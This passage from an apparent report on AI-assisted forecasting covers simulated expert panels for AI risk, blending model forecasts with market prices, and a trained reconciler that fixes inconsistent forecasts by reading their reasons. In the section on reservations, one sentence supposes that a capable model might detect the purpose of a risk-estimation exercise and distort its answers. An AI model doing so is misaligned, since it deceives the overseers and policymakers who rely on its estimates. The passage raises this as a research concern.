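| Cybench | 0.97 | 4.5 | 0.98 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 5.6 | 0.93 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels did much better than a simple guess, but the test was easier than real risk estimation because most of the hidden rates lay between rates the panels could see. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, the situation most like estimating the risk from a future AI. The panels also relied heavily on knowing which agents they were judging. Without the names of the agents and tests, the correlations for Cybench and CyberGym fell to −0.22 and −0.40. The panels answered only once, so the test doesn't show whether discussion improves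 their estimates.

The study also repeated three surveys of human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated the chance that criminals with AI help could develop working malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed by 16.6. A simulated panel can therefore be close to one group of experts and far from another. The simulated experts' estimates rose with task difficulty here, perhaps because each expert could see its own earlier answers.

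On the ransomware questions, the simulated experts' estimates of the ransom were far too low at first. Their instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five experts on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which was 70% too low. That error is as large as the biggest gap in the original ransomware comparison, although that comparison used a different model and the gap may have had other causes. The researchers found the mistake by reading the experts' reasons. Averaging more experts' estimates would not have revealed it, because most of the experts made it. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

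The third survey was about how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for the human experts. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

A simulated panel is at least easier to consult again than the human experts, who would have taken months to reconvene. When the researchers added ice measurements published after the original survey, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%.

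### Reservations about simulated experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, considers simulated experts promising but notes that few studies have tested whether their estimates are accurate, as opposed to consistent and plausible. It adds that human experts disagree so much on these questions that agreement with them is a weak test, and that the estimates reflect whatever was common in the models' training data.

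Another concern is circularity, since the model estimating the risk from AI is the kind of AI being assessed. A model that underestimates AI capabilities would also underestimate every risk factor that depends on them, and switching to another model might not help if both had learned from similar text. A more capable model might detect the purpose of the exercise and distort its answers. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept a simulated expert's judgement than a person's, even if the two are equally accurate. The paper therefore recommends more research on combining AI estimates with human oversight.

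### Pooling AI forecasts with market prices

The clearest evidence on mixed panels comes from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. The price works as a pooled forecast, made mostly by people. Alur and colleagues combined such prices with the AIA Forecaster's probabilities in a weighted average, choosing the weights that gave the lowest (best) Brier score. They tested each question with weights fitted to the other questions. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, instead fixed the weights in advance and averaged the forecasts of four models.

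| Test | Weight on AI | AI alone | Market alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, 76 easier questions | 0.87 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Alur and colleagues, 1,610 harder questions | 0.33 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| *ForecastGym*, final forecasts | 0.50 | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.189 |
| *ForecastGym*, final forecasts | 0.20 | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 |

On the harder questions, the AI was less accurate than the market but still improved the blend. In *ForecastGym*, it made the blend worse even with a weight of only 0.20. The difference comes from how much the errors overlapped. If *A* and *M* are the Brier scores of the AI and the market, and *w* is the weight on the AI, the blend scores

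*w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*M* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*

where *C* is the average product of the two forecasts' errors. When the AI is the less accurate of the two, giving it some weight helps only if *C* is smaller than *M*. The scores for the harder questions imply that *C* was about 0.096, below the market's 0.111. In *ForecastGym*, *C* was about 0.180, slightly above the market's 0.176, so no weight on those models would have helped. Outcome noise does not distort this comparison, because it adds the same amount to *C* and *M*.

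The best weight is uncertain even where blending works. For the harder questions, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, and it may be too narrow because the 1,610 questions came from only 322 events, each asked about on five dates. For the easier questions, the interval ran from 0.42 to 1.00, and the blend did worse than the AI alone. With perfectly chosen weights, the blend would have done at least as well as the AI, since giving the market no weight was an option, so the loss probably came from estimating the weights from so few questions.

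Adding an individual expert's predictions to a model's does not always improve them. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared how well people and models predicted the success of business ventures. Combining the best person with the best model gave a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, no better than the model alone. No other pairing of a person and a model helped.

### When a less accurate person helps

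Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. In the earlier example, averaging ten runs of a model gave a typical error of 0.153, which more runs would barely reduce. A person with a typical error of 0.25 is much less accurate than a single run, whose typical error is 0.180. But if the person's errors are unrelated to the model's, combining the person's forecast with the ten-run average and giving the person 27% of the weight reduces the typical error to 0.131.

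The person stops helping in this way if the correlation between their errors and those of the model's average reaches 0.61. A useful human panel member therefore has information that the model lacks, such as how the organisation's own system has been behaving. A better forecaster whose information comes from the same public reports as the model's may add little.

Some formulas for combining people with models depend on this separation. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) examines one that starts with the model's probability and uses the person's track record to update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.80 and a person says "yes", it will happen. If that person says "yes" three times as often before events that happen as before events that don't, the formula multiplies the model's odds of 4 to 1 by 3. The result is odds of 12 to 1,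 or a probability of 0.92. The formula assumes that the person's prediction is independent of the model's. If the person got their answer from the same model, it adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.80.

### People who consult the same model

People who ask an AI for advice give it a lot of weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast. On average, they moved 55% of the way toward advice from a personal AI and 65% toward advice from a company's AI. When they saw both recommendations, they gave their own first forecast only 35% of the weight. The final forecasts were more accurate on average.

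Consulting the same AI can make a panel's average less accurate even when it makes each person more accurate. Suppose 20 people make independent errors of typically 0.20, and all of them consult an AI with a typical error of 0.15 that is unrelated to theirs. If everyone moves 55% of the way toward its answer, each person's typical error falls to 0.122. But the typical error of their average rises from 0.045 to 0.085, because all 20 forecasts now contain the same AI error. The errors of any two people then have a correlation of 0.46, so the average of a panel of any size is at most as accurate as the average of 2.2 people with independent errors of the same size.

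With these numbers, advice improves the average of a panel of up to four people and worsens the average of a larger one. The harm would be smaller if the people's errors were already correlated before the advice, as they usually are to some degree. It is unclear how far this already happens in public forecasting, because the test of human crowds in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* was too weak to rule it out. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns that careless use of AI advice may undermine the benefits of human diversity.

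An organisation can avoid the problem by collecting people's forecasts before they see the AI's. In the example, averaging the 20 original forecasts and then adding the AI's once, with a weight of 8%, gives a typical error of 0.043, slightly lower than without the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy.

Letting people combine their own judgments with an AI's can produce larger errors than using the AI alone. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), people who delegated the task to an AI had an average error of 10.4, compared with 5.5 for the AI alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess they had already made had an average error of 31.7, worse than people working without AI. Only nine people used the AI this way, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

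## Repair that reads the evaluators' reasons, November 2026

When two estimates contradict each other, projection changes both, because the numbers alone are not enough to tell which one is wrong. Yuan and colleagues give an election example. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the 5% estimate cannot be higher. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. If the right probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both estimates improve. But if they are 0.40 and 0.30, the 1% estimate was exactly right and projection makes it worse.

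The reasons behind the two estimates could help repair the inconsistency between them. One estimate may rest on how the party chose its candidate, and the other on opinion polls and the state of the economy. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues published a method that trains a language model to read such reasons and revise the estimates accordingly.

### Accuracy on the whole set and on one question

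The election example is consistent with de Finetti's result that projection never increases the total squared error. If the right probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared distance from them falls from 0² + 0.20² = 0.040 to 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.025, because the estimate for winning by at least 5% improves more than the estimate for winning by at least 1% worsens. The guarantee covers the two questions together, so it doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether the candidate will win by at least 1%.

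Companies that forecast sales have the same problem, because their forecasts for single products have to add up to the forecast for the whole business. *Nonlinear reconciliation* (2025) cites a theorem that projection reduces the overall error across all such forecasts. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* that individual forecasts can still get worse. In several case studies the forecast for the grand total got worse, and that is often the one managers care about most.

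Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to hold chosen forecasts fixed and adjust only the others. Holding the 1% estimate at 0.40 lowers the 5% estimate from 0.50 to 0.40. If the right probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared distance is then only 0.010. But if they are 0.60 and 0.50, the total rises from 0.040 to 0.050, because the repair has moved a correct estimate to match a wrong one. Holding a forecast fixed therefore means giving up de Finetti's guarantee.

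Weights are a milder remedy. *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* (Levinstein, 2018) describes a version of the Brier score that multiplies each squared error by the importance of the question. If the 1% question counts nine times as much as the 5% question, the nearest coherent pair is 0.41 and 0.41, and the guarantee applies to the weighted total. But a large weight mostly keeps an estimate close to its original value. If the 1% estimate should have been 0.50, the weighted repair removes a tenth of its error, while the ordinary one removes half.

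Levinstein argues that how much a question matters often depends on what else is true, and that a score whose weights vary in this way is no longer proper. Suppose the organisation decides that its forecast for B, an incident in the first half of the year, matters only if A happens, an incident at any time this year. If the right probabilities are 0.40 for A and 0.25 for B, then B happens in 0.25/0.40 = 62.5% of the cases that count. An evaluator gets the best expected score by reporting 0.625 for B, so the score would reward an incoherent forecast in which B is more probable than A.

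### How the method works

Yuan and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a group of related ones. These include its negation and a chain of nested events, each of which implies the next. For some questions there is also a partition, a list of alternatives of which exactly one must happen.
2. Another model call checks the logical relationships and rejects groups that lack them.
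3. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 forecasts each question separately, using web searches restricted to material from before the question's release. It gives a probability, a brief explanation, and up to five points each for "yes", for "no" and on what remains uncertain.
4. A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, acts as the reconciler. It reads the questions, probabilities and reasons for the whole group and answers "yes" or "no" to one of the questions. The revised forecast is the probability it gives to "yes" as its next word, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It does this for every question in the group.

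Groups average 7.2 questions, including the original. The researchers checked 50 approved examples of each kind of relationship by hand and found no mistakes, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8% for each kind.

The reconciler learns from past questions by minimising a loss with three parts:

*L* = 0.33 *L*(accuracy) + 0.34 *L*(closeness) + 0.33 *L*(consistency)

If *q*ᵢ is GPT-5.1's forecast for question *i*, *p*ᵢ the revised forecast and *y*ᵢ the outcome, the accuracy part is the average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² over the original questions. The closeness part is the average of (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)² over all questions, including the generated ones. The consistency part averages one penalty per rule:

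- for a question and its negation, (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)²
- for a partition, (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ − 1)²
- for a nested chain, five times the average amount by which the probability falls from one event to the next, broader one, with rises counted as zero

Suppose the 5% question is the original and the right probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30. The expected losses given here leave out the noise in the outcome, which is the same for every forecast. Keeping GPT-5.1's probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50 has an expected loss of 0.178, nearly all of it for inconsistency. Projecting them to 0.45 and 0.45 reduces the loss to 0.0083. Forecasts of 0.40 and 0.32 reduce it further, to 0.0056, because they are more accurate, although they are further from GPT-5.1's probabilities. A model can learn to make this larger change only if something in the questions or reasons distinguishes this case from one in which 0.50 was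 right.

Rewarding consistency alone can make a model's answers uninformative. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small language models to give probabilities that no one could bet against for a sure profit. Contradictions between statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but half the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term to the loss prevented this without making the models worse at their task. Even with that term, the largest model was almost perfectly coherent partly because it had become nearly certain of most of its answers.

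The accuracy part of Yuan and colleagues' loss discourages both kinds of failure on the original questions. The loss includes no outcomes for the generated questions, so their forecasts depend on the closeness part and on their logical links to the original questions.

### The test on ForecastBench

The reconciler trained on ForecastBench questions released between March 2025 and February 2026. The test used 243 market questions and 1,344 questions about data series, all released between May and July 2026, too late for either model to have learned the outcomes in training. Each type counts for half of the result, so a market question has about 5.5 times the weight of a data question.

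Yuan and colleagues compared their method with five others. Shrinkage moves each forecast toward the average of its group, and moves it further when repeated runs vary a lot. Fixed extremizing multiplies the log odds by √3, the Platt scaling used by the AIA Forecaster. In zero-shot reconciliation, GPT-5.1 receives the questions, its own forecasts and the rules, but not its reasons, and has to return a coherent set of forecasts without special training.

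The table gives Brier scores on the original questions and changes relative to GPT-5.1's single forecasts. Negative changes are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Change in Brier score | Change in negation violations | Change in partition violations | Change in nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one run | 0.1517 | | | | |
| Trained reconciler | 0.1375 | −9.32% | −88.9% | −90.2% | −82.5% |
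| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | −6.57% | −76.2% | −21.2% | −53.5% |
| Projection | 0.1474 | −2.79% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Shrinkage | 0.1503 | −0.88% | −15.2% | −1.3% | −23.7% |
| Fixed extremizing | 0.1542 | +1.68% | +61.4% | −4.9% | +5.3% |
| Zero-shot reconciliation | 0.1577 | +3.98% | −100% | −100% | −100% |

The reconciler improved on GPT-5.1's single forecasts (p = 0.001), and three training runs gave similar gains, from 8.7% to 9.8%. But its lead over the average of ten runs was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Some of the data questions differ only in their end dates, and the significance test treated these as independent, so its p-values may be too low.

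An organisation that wants one accurate number could therefore do about as well by averaging ten runs as by using the reconciler. For a whole group of forecasts, the reconciler leaves far fewer contradictions and needs about seven GPT-5.1 runs, compared with about 72 for averaging ten runs of every question.

Perfect coherence was easy to get and did not guarantee accuracy. Zero-shot reconciliation satisfied every rule but had the worst Brier score in the table. Andrews and Sarkar had also nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions just by asking about all 14 possible events for a stock in one query.

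Projection improved accuracy less than the theorem might suggest, because the table scores only the original questions. GPT-5.1 was worse at the generated negations, with a Brier score of 0.176. Projecting each question together with its negation, while ignoring the other rules, would have averaged a better forecast with a worse one. The published figures imply that both questions would then have scored 0.1524. The pair's total would have fallen from 0.328 to 0.305, as de Finetti's result guarantees, but the original questions would have scored slightly worse. Projection's 2.79% gain must therefore have come from the partitions and nested chains.

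Averaging repeated runs reduced violations much more for negations than for partitions. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes nine-tenths of the sampling noise. The figures then imply that noise caused about 85% of the squared violations for negations but only about 24% for partitions. The rest of the partition error recurs from run to run, so more runs would not remove it. With GPT-OSS-120B, averaging up to five runs reduced incoherence only modestly, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five.

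Fixed extremizing had improved the same laboratory's AIA Forecaster, where Alur and colleagues applied it to the mean of ten runs of o3. Here it was applied to single runs of GPT-5.1. Extremizing a single run also magnifies its sampling noise, and GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3 did. A factor fitted to the training questions would have been a stronger baseline than √3.

### Where the improvement came from

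Yuan and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of their method at a time. The version without related questions instead reads ten runs of the same question, including the reasons from each.

| Version | Change in Brier score | Change in negation and partition violations | Change in nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| No written reasons | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |
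| No related questions | −8.88% | −58% | −50% |
| No consistency part in the loss | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 as reconciler | −5.83% | −18% | −2% |

Without the reasons, the reconciler lost most of its gain in accuracy (p = 0.0002) but remained nearly as consistent. It was about as accurate without the related questions (p = 0.78) or without the penalty for contradictions in its loss (p = 0.70), but in both cases it left far more contradictions. So the reasons, together with training on outcomes, seem to improve accuracy, while the related questions and the penalty improve consistency. This counts a little against the idea that contradictions offer an opportunity to make forecasts more accurate, because the reconciler was almost as accurate when it never saw a related question.

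The evidence that training helps is weaker than the evidence that reading the evaluators' reasons helps. Untrained GPT-5.1, given the same material, improved the Brier score by 5.83%, and the trained model's lead over it could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The untrained model did slightly worse than a plain average of ten runs, which fits Alur and colleagues' finding that a model asked only to merge forecasts does worse than the mean of those forecasts.

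Better calibration alone probably does not explain the result. The version without reasons was also trained on outcomes and received every probability in the group, so it could have learned to extremize, shrink or project them. But it gained only about as much as ordinary projection.

The reconciler may also have reduced some of the error that all of GPT-5.1's runs share. Averaging ten runs gave a score of 0.1417, and by the same calculation as before, averaging an unlimited number would have given about 0.1406. The reconciler scored 0.1375. If the difference between those last two scores is real, removing sampling noise cannot explain all of the reconciler's improvement. A model trained on outcomes can learn which kinds of reasons tend to mislead GPT-5.1, much as the external version of Lindley and colleagues' method uses a person's record to correct answers that are already coherent.

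Reasons can also carry evidence from one run to another. Each run did its own searches, so one may have found an article that the others missed. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, each AI agent received some evidence that the others lacked, and the agents then exchanged reasons. On 375 prediction-market questions, their Brier score was 12% to 18% better than those of the strongest competing systems. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all the agents had the same evidence. A reconciler would probably also gain less from reading the reasons if every run had read the same few pages.

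### Contradictions and shared errors that remain

The reconciler reduces contradictions but does not eliminate them. The typical gap (root mean square) between 1 and the sum of a question's and its negation's probabilities fell from 0.22 to 0.07. For partitions, it fell from 0.47 to 0.15. If an incident would cost $1 million, a gap of 0.07 still puts two teams' expected losses $70,000 apart when one team uses the question's probability and the other uses the negation's. Projecting the reconciler's forecasts would remove the gap. For negations alone, this would raise the Brier score on the original questions by about 0.0005, a small loss of accuracy that is worth accepting if several teams have to use the numbers.

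The method handles only negations, partitions and nested events, and someone must specify in advance how the questions are related. It does not cover conditional probabilities, which the cyberattack models multiply in series. Paleka and colleagues found that checks on conditional probabilities were the best guide to accuracy. The method also reconciles each group separately, so the forecasts for two original questions can still contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time prevented them from extending it to large numbers of related forecasts.

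All the forecasts came from one model, GPT-5.1, and all the questions from one benchmark. A reconciler trained on one model's forecasts may do worse on another's. Training also requires known outcomes, which many AI risk questions will not have for years. An organisation could train a reconciler on everyday forecasting questions and apply it to risk estimates, but nobody has shown that the skill transfers.

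The forecaster and the reconciler may also make the same mistakes. Suppose every run of GPT-5.1 misreads an audit in the same way and returns 0.20 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.80 for not-A. These numbers are coherent and the reasons all agree, so the reconciler, which has no access to the audit itself, has no contradiction to work from. Using a model from another company as the reconciler gives some protection, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. The improvement in the average Brier score does not show how often the reconciler corrects GPT-5.1's large errors and how often it repeats them, but an organisation with enough resolved questions could check.
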